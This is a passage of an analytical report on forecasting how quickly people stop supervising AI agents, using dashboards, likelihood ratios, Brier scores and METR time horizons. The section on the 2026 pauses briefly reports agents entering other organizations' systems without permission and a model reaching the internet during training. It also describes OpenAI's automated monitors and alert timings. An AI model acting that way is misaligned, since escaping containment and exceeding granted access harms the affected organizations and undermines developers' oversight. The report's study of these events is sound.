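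Driverless taxis offer a rough test of the ranking. According to Quartz, Waymo began an employees-only service in San Francisco in February 2021, with safety drivers still in the cars. Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) describes employees' first rides without a driver in March 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo carry the public without a driver from November 18, 2022 (CPUC, 2022), and let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge fares at any hour from August 10, 2023 (CPUC, 2023). On October 2, a Cruise taxi was involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced on October 24 that Cruise could no longer run cars without a driver, though it could still test them with one. Internal use, public service and the response to an incident therefore came in the expected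 order, but insurance did not, because Di Lillo and colleagues submitted the first claims study on September 3, seven weeks before the suspension.

That exception is less serious than it looks, since the study concerned Waymo, not Cruise, and measured claims without setting a price. The agreement is also weaker because California allowed only a manufacturer's own employees, contractors or designees to operate test vehicles, so the law dictated part of the sequence. The suspension also reflected more than safety, since KQED reports that the DMV also faulted Cruise for failing to disclose full details of the collision.

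### What would refute the ranking

The six thresholds make 15 pairs. Once an analyst has dated the thresholds in five sectors outside software, the ranking should match the observed order of at least ten pairs in the median sector. If the sectors were independent, random orders would reach that median only about 9% of the time. A median of nine or fewer would be a good reason to abandon the ranking. Regulated sectors need a separate test, using a ranking that puts contracts and insurance conditions first.

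Some single results would also undermine this account. If logs showed that ordinary customers usually passed the halfway mark before developers' staff and experienced users, better information would not explain who moves first. If insurers in several unregulated sectors priced supervision before enterprises stopped requiring approval, insurance pricing would be a leading indicator, and the premise that institutions move slowly would be wrong. If hospitals and banks followed the same order as consumer software, regulated work would not need a separate ranking.

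If incidents and enterprise defaults swapped places, it would matter much less, because the confidence in both places is only 40%. A failure to reach the later thresholds at all would be more serious. Individuals might let their agents act alone for years while most enterprises still required a person to approve payments, customer messages and deletions. The first two places would then be correct, but their indicators would have been misleading about the sector as a whole.

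## Building a dashboard and forecasting from it

The six thresholds in the ranking have no dates yet. An analyst can add dates as evidence arrives by keeping a dashboard, a table of data series updated on a fixed schedule. The dashboard also provides a basis for forecasts that others can check later.

### Choosing and specifying the series

Eight to twelve series are enough to cover the six families. A longer list would add little, because much of the extra material would come from the same few companies. An analyst can set up the dashboard in five steps:

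1. Choose at least one series from each family, plus one that measures exposure.
2. Write down each series' source, sector, threshold, update interval, publication delay and known bias before looking at new values.
3. Save a dated copy of each source at every check, even if it seems not to have changed.
4. Mark a value that nobody has published as missing, and never carry the last value forward.
5. Note which announcement each value came from.

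The table shows how a dashboard might have looked at the end of November 2026. The values are real, but the thresholds are only examples.

| Series | Source and sector | Threshold | Updates and delay | Known bias | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use: interventions per Claude Code session by Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's posts; software | Below 2 | Irregular; about two months | Splitting a job into shorter sessions lowers it | 3.3 in December 2025; missing since |
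| Internal use: successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in which people intervened | OpenAI's posts; AI research | Below 25% | Irregular; one to two months | Leaves out failed and uncertain tasks | Over 50%, January to July 2026 |
| Defaults: Claude Code's starting mode for individuals | Anthropic's release notes; software | No person approves actions | Monthly check; days | One product | Passed on August 14, 2026 |
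| Defaults: Codex's starting mode for individuals | OpenAI's documentation; software | No person approves actions | Monthly check; days | One product | Missing |
| Defaults: starting mode of Claude's office apps for enterprises | Anthropic's announcements; office work | No person approves actions | Monthly check; days | Administrators can override it | Missing |
| Contracts: areas in which Anthropic requires human review of recommendations | Anthropic's usage policy; regulated work | Any area dropped | Irregular; none | Customers may not comply | 11, since November 12, 2026 |
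| Insurance: insurers that tie price or cover to human approval | Filings and published policies; all sectors | Three insurers | Quarterly check; unknown | Misses private quotations | None known |
| Incidents: share of customer incidents in which nobody approved the action | AI Incident Database; all sectors | 50% | Continuous; often months | News reports often omit who approved what | Missing |
| Legal cases: appeal rulings on responsibility for unapproved actions | Court records; all sectors | First ruling | Quarterly check; days | Settlements leave no ruling | None known |
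| Exposure: share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity | Anthropic's study; software | None; used to calculate rates | Irregular; unknown | Covers only software | More than doubled since late 2025 |

Only one of the ten series has passed its threshold. Anthropic publishes the data for five of the ten, so half the dashboard could go empty if it stopped. Most of the values also concern software, so readers can't use the table to date the shift in banking or health care until someone collects figures for those industries.

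Each row needs a precise description because one product can have several defaults. Claude Code defaults to auto mode when a person opens a session in the terminal or VS Code. But according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, if a script starts a run without choosing a mode, the run begins in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for that approval. Manual mode is also the default for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. An analyst who recorded "auto" for the whole product would be wrong about some health-care customers, who belong to the kind of regulated sector that is likely to adopt autonomy late.

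Companies also edit old pages, so the dated copies matter. Anthropic's August 7 announcement now opens with an update from October 22. Its headline includes an Ultra plan that Help Net Security did not list in its August 10 report. In late November the announcement still described auto mode as optional for Enterprise customers, which conflicts with the current documentation. The dashboard needs a rule for resolving these conflicts, such as preferring the documentation for the current version.

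Missing values need their own mark, as the first row shows. If the analyst repeated the figure of 3.3 interventions for every month of 2026, a chart would show eleven months of stability that no outsider has observed.

### A single index or a panel of series

An analyst can show the series side by side in a panel or average them into one composite index, as the Conference Board does with the ten components of its leading index. Averaging requires a common scale, such as one that runs from 0, when people approve everything, to 100, when the series reaches its threshold.

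Averaging four scores that each have an independent error of about ten points reduces the error to about five, because the errors partly cancel out. They cancel much less when the scores share a source. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still be off by about nine points. A composite of four Anthropic figures would therefore look more precise than it was.

A composite also hides disagreement between early and late indicators. These two invented sectors have the same average:

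| Series | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal use | 95 | 50 |
| Defaults for individuals | 85 | 50 |
| Defaults for enterprises | 15 | 50 |
| Insurance priced by supervision | 5 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

In sector A, developers and individuals have almost finished changing, while institutions have barely begun to. If the ranking is right, the reference event is still ahead, and enterprise defaults are the row to watch. In sector B, all four series are moving together, so either the ranking doesn't apply there or one outside cause, such as a new law, is affecting them all. The two sectors need different forecasts, but the average doesn't show this.

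The composite can change even if what it measures has not. If the insurance series in sector A stopped, the composite would become the average of the other three, which is 65.

A panel is therefore the better main display. For readers who want fewer numbers, the dashboard could show one average for the early series and another for the late ones, which in sector A would be 90 and 10. The Conference Board likewise publishes its leading and coincident indexes separately, so readers could see in early 2024 that the leading index was falling while the coincident index was rising.

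### From a signal to a probability

When a series passes its threshold, the analyst should change the forecast by an amount others can check. Suppose the analyst estimates a 20% chance that retail banking will reach the reference event within 18 months. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

A major vendor then changes the default for its banking customers so that agents no longer wait for approval. The analyst expects to see this signal in 60% of the sectors where the shift is coming and in 20% of the others. The signal is three times as likely if the shift is coming, so the analyst multiplies the odds by three, from 0.25 to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 43%.

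Next, an insurer drops its condition that staff approve an agent's payments. If this signal is independent of the first and twice as likely when the shift is coming as when it isn't, the forecast rises to 60%.

But suppose the second signal is a survey in which banks report that their agents now act without asking. Much of that may reflect the vendor's new default, which the first signal already captured. Among sectors where such a default has already changed, the analyst expects this survey result in 88% of those heading for the shift and 80% of the others. The ratio is only 1.1, so the forecast rises to 45%.

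| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| New default | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| New default, then an independent signal | 2 | 1.50 | 60% |
| New default, then a signal that mostly repeats it | 1.1 | 0.825 | 45% |

The analyst has to estimate the second ratio among cases where the first signal has already appeared. Treating the survey as independent of the first signal, with a ratio of 2, would raise the forecast by 17 percentage points when it should rise by about two.

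If an analyst looks for a signal and doesn't find it, that is also evidence. The vendor's default would stay the same in 40% of the sectors where the shift was coming and in 80% of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore one half, which would lower the original forecast from 20% to 11%. If the analyst doesn't know what the default is, the ratio is about 1 and the forecast stays at 20%. Recording a missing value as "no change" would therefore wrongly cut the forecast almost in half.

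The ratios are the weak point. There are too few sectors to estimate them precisely, so an analyst should try a range. For example, a range of 2 to 5 for the new default's ratio gives a forecast of 33% to 56% after the first signal.

### One announcement in several series

Repeated signals are common because one vendor's announcement can affect several rows. In a single post on August 7, Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default for individuals and teams, reported that it was also the default for all internal Claude Code use, gave figures on users' own settings, and named companies, including Adobe, that had made auto mode their standard. An analyst could have updated four series from that post and mistaken them for four independent signals.

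News coverage seems to add more signals. Help Net Security described the plan on August 10, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that the new default had taken effect. Hall's article helps confirm the date of the change, but it adds almost no evidence that a shift is coming.

Expert opinion can repeat one source in the same way. On November 5, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that many people then reconsidered their forecasts, and names an update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as one of the most prominent reactions. An analyst who counted METR's assessment and the revised forecasts as separate evidence would be counting much of the same investigation twice.

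Recording which announcement each value came from helps the analyst avoid counting the same evidence twice. Before changing a forecast, the analyst can group new values by announcement, give the most informative one its full likelihood ratio, and give the others ratios close to 1. Those ratios may still be slightly above 1 if the values add separate information. For example, Anthropic's internal default is a separate fact from its public default, even though both appeared in the same post.

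### Three forecast questions

Forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different events. For example, thezvi points out that AI "timelines" can refer to any of several milestones. Writing exact resolution rules in advance avoids this problem.

Anthropic's documentation indicates that Claude Code already starts in auto mode for enterprise customers in the terminal and VS Code, so Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is a better subject for a forecast about these customers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced on October 23 that Enterprise customers could use Cowork and the ordinary chat product as a single product.

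1. *On June 30, 2027, will new Claude Cowork sessions on Enterprise plans start in a mode in which no person approves the agent's actions?* The source is Anthropic's public documentation on that date. The answer is yes if such a mode applies when neither the user nor an administrator has chosen one. Automated review counts as yes, and so does a default with exceptions for named groups, such as organizations under the HIPAA configuration. An option that administrators can turn on does not count, and neither does a rollout that has reached only some of the other Enterprise customers. If Anthropic merges Cowork into another product, the question applies to that product. If the documentation is silent or contradictory, the question is void.

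2. *By September 30, 2027, will a court rule on whether the nonprofit LASST's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach may proceed?* The source is the court's own record. The answer is yes if a judge grants or denies, even in part, OpenAI's request to dismiss the complaint. A federal court's ruling counts if the case moves there. If the parties settle or LASST withdraws first, the answer is no. The date on the order decides, not the date of the first news report.

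3. *By December 31, 2027, will an insurer publish policy wording that ties cover for an AI agent's mistakes to a person's approval?* The answer is yes if an insurer files a form with a US state regulator, or posts one on its website, that sets a price, limit or condition according to whether a person approves an action before it takes effect. The form must mention AI. A question on an application form does not count, and neither does a broker's account of a private quotation.

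Forecasters can score their answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of yes on the Cowork question scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the answer is yes, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is no. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% and says so will score 0.21 on average by their own estimate. Claiming 90% instead would raise that average to 0.25.

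A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a lucky guess of 100% would get a perfect score of 0. Comparing two forecasters takes dozens of questions, which should come from several families. Someone who always predicted "no change by the deadline" might do very well on insurance and courts in 2027 but badly on product defaults. Averaging the scores within each family would show this, as would comparing them with the scores from that simple rule.

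### What existing trackers measure

Several organizations already track or forecast AI progress, but their main measures don't show how closely people supervise agents in ordinary use.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

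The name "time horizon" is misleading for anyone interested in supervision. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and when agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A bank could use an agent with a horizon of many hours and still approve every payment itself.

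The series also has gaps. In a version of the page whose last logged update is from May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon and warned readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record. It considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Analysts should account for this when setting thresholds on the scale.

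On November 20, METR updated its measurements with new results for public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This result measures ability, but it is relevant to supervision because people are more likely to keep reviewing work that agents do badly.

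Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. It warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the speed-up it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify. The time horizons on its *METR Time Horizons* page come directly from METR, so an analyst shouldn't count that page and METR's own as separate signals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. Its results could help explain why a vendor or an insurer changes course, but a laboratory test doesn't show how many customers still approve an agent's actions.

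The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts, along with forecasters with unusually good records, for probabilities about AI's progress and effects. If it asked its panel the three questions above, the answers would make good starting estimates for the dashboard.

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating AI research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that such forecasts often draw on METR's data, so a new METR result may appear on the dashboard a second time as a revised forecast.

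The companies that sell agents have figures on approvals, interventions and settings. For now, these are the closest thing to a measure of how much people supervise agents in practice, and they are more useful for this purpose than any of the independent trackers.

### How past forecasts turned out

Experts have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

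A more recent forecast was also too low. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, and the low end of its range, 1.3, is the top of Greenblatt's.

METR's estimate may be too high, though. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025, which includes the comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025, may have been unusually slow. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

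Naam argues that influential forecasts have erred in the other direction. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. He uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, Anthropic hasn't released figures of the same detail and quality.

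According to thezvi, METR's finding puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam finds that actual work has fallen well behind it. Both could be right, since METR looked at one company's results on well-specified tasks and Naam looked at messier work at other companies. Whether a forecast came true can therefore depend on which measure someone chooses afterwards.

Performance on messier work probably predicts changes in supervision better than benchmark scores do, because a company is more likely to stop reviewing an agent that succeeds at the company's own tasks. But none of these forecasts was about supervision, so they aren't direct evidence of how well anyone can predict it.

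### How the dashboard can fail

A company may raise its supervised share without improving its oversight. Suppose a bank's agents take 1,000 consequential actions a day, and staff approve 400 of them individually. Under pressure to show more oversight, the bank holds another 300 actions until the evening, when a manager approves the whole list with one click. The supervised share rises from 40% to 70%, though nobody has examined those 300 actions. The pressure would be greater if an insurer offered a discount for a higher share. Planting a few harmless but wrong proposals in the list, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, would show whether the manager reads it.

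Self-reported series can also stop. A company has the strongest reason to stop publishing when its figures look bad, so an unexplained gap may be weak evidence of a change. Outside evaluators can depend on the company too. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic under those conditions. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff members access similar to its own employees', but this is also the company's choice.

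Some data series break without anyone intending it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each task takes. Analysts should name a substitute for each important series in advance, because after a series stops they are likely to choose whichever substitute best fits their forecast.

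A change in how an indicator is defined can look like a change in what it measures. In early 2026, METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. The revision produced a faster estimate of AI progress, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* treated this as the most important part of the update. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March. It still shows the original series beside the current one so readers can compare them.

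A dashboard can handle new definitions in the same way. Suppose a company averaged 3.0 interventions per session in one month under its old definition and 2.4 under a new one. The next month it reports only the new figure, 1.9, which seems to have fallen below the analyst's threshold of 2. But the analyst set that threshold under the old definition, where the figure would be about 2.4 (1.9 × 3.0/2.4), so the series has not yet passed it.

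Finally, analysts can fool themselves by choosing thresholds after seeing the data. Ten series with five possible thresholds each give 50 combinations to try. If each had a 5% chance of fitting the record by accident, and the chances were independent, at least one would fit 92% of the time. Publishing the thresholds with a date before collecting new values guards against this. An analyst who later finds a better threshold can apply it to future data and leave the old one on the dashboard until its deadline passes.

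## Telling a rapid shift from a gradual one

A faster shift gives other institutions less time to respond. If banks handed most of their payments to unsupervised agents within nine months, their annual insurance policies would come up for renewal at most once, and a lawsuit over the first wrong payment would barely have begun. If the shift took five years, insurers and courts could respond while people still approved many of the payments.

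### A definition in numbers

A shift is rapid if the unsupervised share of a sector's consequential agent actions rises from 10% to 90% in under a year, gradual if this takes three years or more, and intermediate otherwise. These cutoffs are conventions, like the threshold of one half for the reference event. Starting at 10% prevents a single early adopter from setting the start date, and stopping at 90% prevents a few firms that never change from delaying the end date indefinitely. If the share levels off at 70%, the shift is incomplete, and an analyst should report that level instead of a speed.

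The definition applies to one sector at a time, because several rapid shifts can add up to a gradual one. Suppose the share rises from 0% to 100% in nine months in each of five equally large sectors, but each sector starts a year after the one before. The combined share would take four years to rise from 10% to 90%.

An analyst can estimate the speed before a sector reaches 90%. New practices often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the end:

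share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *t* is the time in weeks, *m* is the week when the share reaches 50%, and *r* is the growth rate. The share rises by *r*/4 a week at the midpoint and takes about 4.39/*r* weeks to go from 10% to 90%. If that rise takes one year, the share grows by about 2.1 percentage points a week at the midpoint, compared with about 0.7 points if it takes three years.

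### A projection from users' settings

Nobody publishes the unsupervised share for any sector, but one related series has a known growth rate. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Because the share was almost at its midpoint, *r* is about 4 × 0.01, or 0.04 a week.

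| | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly growth | 1 point throughout | 1 point at the midpoint, less elsewhere |
| Time from June 2026 to 90% | About 40 weeks | About 55 weeks |
| Date of 90% | Around the end of March 2027 | Around early July 2027 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 80 weeks | About 110 weeks |

Both projections count as intermediate under the definition. The logistic curve is more plausible, because the straight line would put the share at zero in early July 2025, when Claude Code had already been available for more than four months. But the share and its growth rate can't show where the curve will level off. If a fifth of users never write a standing rule, the share could have grown just as fast in June and still stop at 80%.

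The series is also a poor proxy for unsupervised action. It counts users, so a programmer whose agent runs ten commands a day counts the same as one whose agent runs a thousand. A rule stays in the settings until someone deletes it, so the share can rise easily but rarely falls. Everyone in the series uses the same coding product, so the series can't show what is happening in banks or hospitals.

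The new default of August 14 made the series even harder to interpret. Users in auto mode see few prompts and have little reason to write a rule. Suppose 580 of 1,000 users had a rule in August, and 400 people then joined, 40 of whom wrote one. The share with a rule would fall from 58% to 44%, even though more people than before were letting their agents act without approval.

Code review provides a second measure, closer to the reference event. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, in projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). Of these pull requests, 44.3% had no human reviewer. People had reviewed 87.5% of those from Cursor and 78.3% from GitHub Copilot, but only 38.7% from OpenAI's Codex and 33.3% from Claude Code.

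The true share of unsupervised merges may be lower, because a programmer can read a change and merge it without leaving a formal review. Chance could also move the result from a sample of 230 by about six points either way, so the share without a reviewer may already have passed one half. One sample can't show how fast the share is changing, but a second of the same size would help. A difference of about nine points between the two would be unlikely to be chance. Near the midpoint of a one-year shift, the share would rise that much in a little over four weeks, compared with about 13 weeks in a three-year shift.

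### Five signs of a rapid shift

Since the share itself is so hard to obtain, an analyst also needs signs that are visible from outside:

| Sign | Rapid shift | Gradual shift | Evidence by late November 2026 | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between threshold dates | Shrink | Stay the same or grow | No threshold has a date | Unknown |
| Length of agents' turns | The typical turn gets longer | Only the longest turns do | The median stayed near 45 seconds until February | Gradual |
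| Spread beyond software | Within months | After years | No other field had more than a few percent of agent actions in early 2026 | Gradual |
| Enterprise defaults | Follow individual ones within months | Follow after a year or more | Cloud customers got Claude Code's new default six weeks after individuals | Rapid |
| Reversals after incidents | Few and short | Frequent and lasting | Developers paused some training, but Anthropic kept loosening its public defaults | Rapid, weakly |

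Two signs suggest a rapid shift, two suggest a gradual one, and one is unknown. The evidence for a gradual shift is older, since most of it comes from Anthropic's February study, which appeared before auto mode existed. Repeating the study now might change the count.

The median turn length may also understate the change. Claude Code was gaining users quickly, and short turns from cautious new users could hold the median down while everyone else's turns got longer.

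Newer evidence of slow change comes from outside ordinary software work. In November 2026, *PegasusAI Studio* reported that its agents for scientific workflows still started at the "approve" setting, and that its developers had not moved any class of action to autopilot. A scientist must still confirm every workflow before the agent submits it. This is only one platform, but its developers could have loosened supervision and chose not to.

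The enterprise evidence comes mainly from one vendor. GitHub took a smaller step in March, when it let administrators turn off a check on its Copilot coding agent to get faster results. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), a person must approve the automated jobs, such as tests, that run on the agent's changes unless an administrator turns this requirement off. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. If several vendors made skipping such checks the default within a few months, that would be much stronger evidence of a rapid shift.

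### The gap between ability and permission

The main argument for expecting a sudden jump is that agents can already do more than users let them do. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang". If the gap is large, the unsupervised share can rise without a better model, because people only have to change a setting or a rule. When Claude Code's default changed, an agent that waited for approval in a session on August 13 could act without it in a new session two days later, using the same model.

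How far agent autonomy can rise at once depends on how much agents can already do reliably but aren't yet allowed to do unsupervised. Suppose a bank's agents could take 80% of its consequential actions as reliably as its staff do, but the bank lets them take only 20% unsupervised. A single decision by its risk committee could raise that share to 80% within a month. If the agents could handle only 25% of the actions that well, the same decision would raise the share to 25%, and any further increase would have to wait for better agents.

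Anthropic's evidence for a large gap is suggestive. The smooth growth of Claude Code's longest turns across model releases implies that existing models could handle longer turns than users had been giving them. Anthropic also notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one in a thousand of its turns in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

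Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, partly because METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences. The five hours are also how long the task would take a person. An agent working seven times as fast could finish it in about 43 minutes, so both figures could be right even if there is no gap.

The other reply is that users have good reasons to hold back, and that better models remove only some of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about their work with coding agents. Of the answers about granting agents more autonomy, 66% mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it, and 59% mentioned keeping agents bounded, observable or reversible, for example through adjustable permissions and safeguards for sensitive data. Many answers mentioned both.

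Vendors could meet the request for permission controls sooner than the one for reliability, because they can add controls to an existing product, while reliability may need better models. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy, without supervising every action. With those controls, the agent would act unsupervised within the developer's limits, so the gap could close quickly for developers like this one.

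Liability could prolong the gap between what agents can do and what companies let them do. A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes may prefer that an employee approve each payment, even if the agent makes fewer errors than the employee. After a new model is released, the company can still discipline or retrain the employee, and it can show a court or an insurer that someone was responsible.

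Habit can make a shift gradual or rapid. At the software company Zup, developers could choose between approving every file edit and command and letting the internal coding agent run with little interruption. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes their move to the second mode as "organic and self-paced", which suggests a gradual shift, since each person has to build trust separately. But close supervision is tiring. In the survey, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand. These developers may readily stop approving each action when a vendor offers an alternative.

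The gap is therefore probably large in coding, where users accepted looser settings without waiting for a new model. There is much less evidence that it is large in work where errors are hard to detect or reverse.

### What time horizons add

The gap will widen if agents improve faster than users loosen supervision. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would pass 16 hours in about seven months, and METR considered its earlier tasks unreliable beyond that point. METR's November update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, though Kinniment and colleagues' title describes them as "getting harder to measure".

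Growth was weaker on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a program rewards successful attempts. This training works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction.

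Companies can also drop human review more easily where a program can check the work. Longer time horizons are therefore better evidence for a rapid shift in software than in medicine or law, and they may widen the gap between sectors.

Even in software, a 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. It may be good enough for an overnight experiment, where a failed attempt wastes only some computing, but it is far too low for payments. If Naam is right that agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks, much of the apparent gap between what agents can do and what they are allowed to do exists because benchmarks overstate their ability, and less of the shift can happen without better models.

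The uneven scale that Fithian found mostly affects comparisons with older models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the unevenness doesn't explain recent growth.

AI models will probably keep improving. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, Infobae reports. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

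### The pauses of 2026

Developers also slowed some of their own work in 2026, mostly after their agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission:

| Measure | When | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI's hold on larger runs | Longer than the first pause | The largest planned reinforcement learning runs |
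| OpenAI's second pause | After September 20, until October 1 | Training and internal use of its most advanced models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on November 18 | Release of the model |
| Anthropic's limits on testing | Announced October 9 | Live internet access in internal evaluations |

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggested in August that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause.

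The two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it paused after a model found a way onto the internet on September 20 and resumed on October 1, so the second pause lasted at most 11 days. If the pauses delayed everything that followed by their full length, a shift of 110 weeks would take about 3% longer.

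They also applied more to developing new models than to the freedom customers gave existing ones. OpenAI kept working on customer products during the August restrictions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for individuals four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, and released the version that changed it for cloud customers around the time of the second. About two weeks after restricting its own tests in October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

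Restricting a test while leaving a supervised or filtered product unchanged can make sense, because developers sometimes test models without the safeguards that customers get. An analyst therefore can't treat a pause in training as evidence that customers are supervising their agents more closely.

The second pause interrupted some use of agents. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed internal use of its most advanced models along with training. A weekly count of these models' unsupervised actions would have shown a drop in late September and a recovery in October, while a quarterly count might not have shown the interruption.

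The lasting changes could matter more than the pauses. OpenAI plans to keep its most advanced models off the live internet during training until better safeguards, in its words, "justify broader internet access" (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Slower releases would delay customers who are waiting for a more reliable agent, but not those who already trust the one they have.

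Most of the added oversight is automated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitors that check a model's activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert reports a likely serious breach and staff can't rule it out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. These measures may prevent much harm, but many actions will still count as unsupervised because they will have taken effect before a person sees the alert.

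Not all other developers have slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If only some vendors hold back, customers who want more autonomous agents can switch to the others.

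### A jump that looks like a trend

A new default can make an intermediate shift look rapid. Suppose a sector's unsupervised share rises by one point a week for 20 weeks, and a new default adds another 25 points in one of those weeks. The share goes from 25% to 70%, an average of 2.25 points a week, which is above the 2.1-point threshold for a rapid shift. An analyst who extended this average would expect the sector to reach 90% in about nine more weeks, but at the underlying rate of one point a week it would take 20.

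The 25-point jump is real, because those actions now run without human approval, and it brings the 90% date closer. But the vendor can't make the same change twice, so an analyst should count the jump once and base the forecast on the growth before and after it. If the jump came from a new definition of "unsupervised" instead, nothing changed in practice, and the analyst should remove it from the series.

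### Hidden internal use

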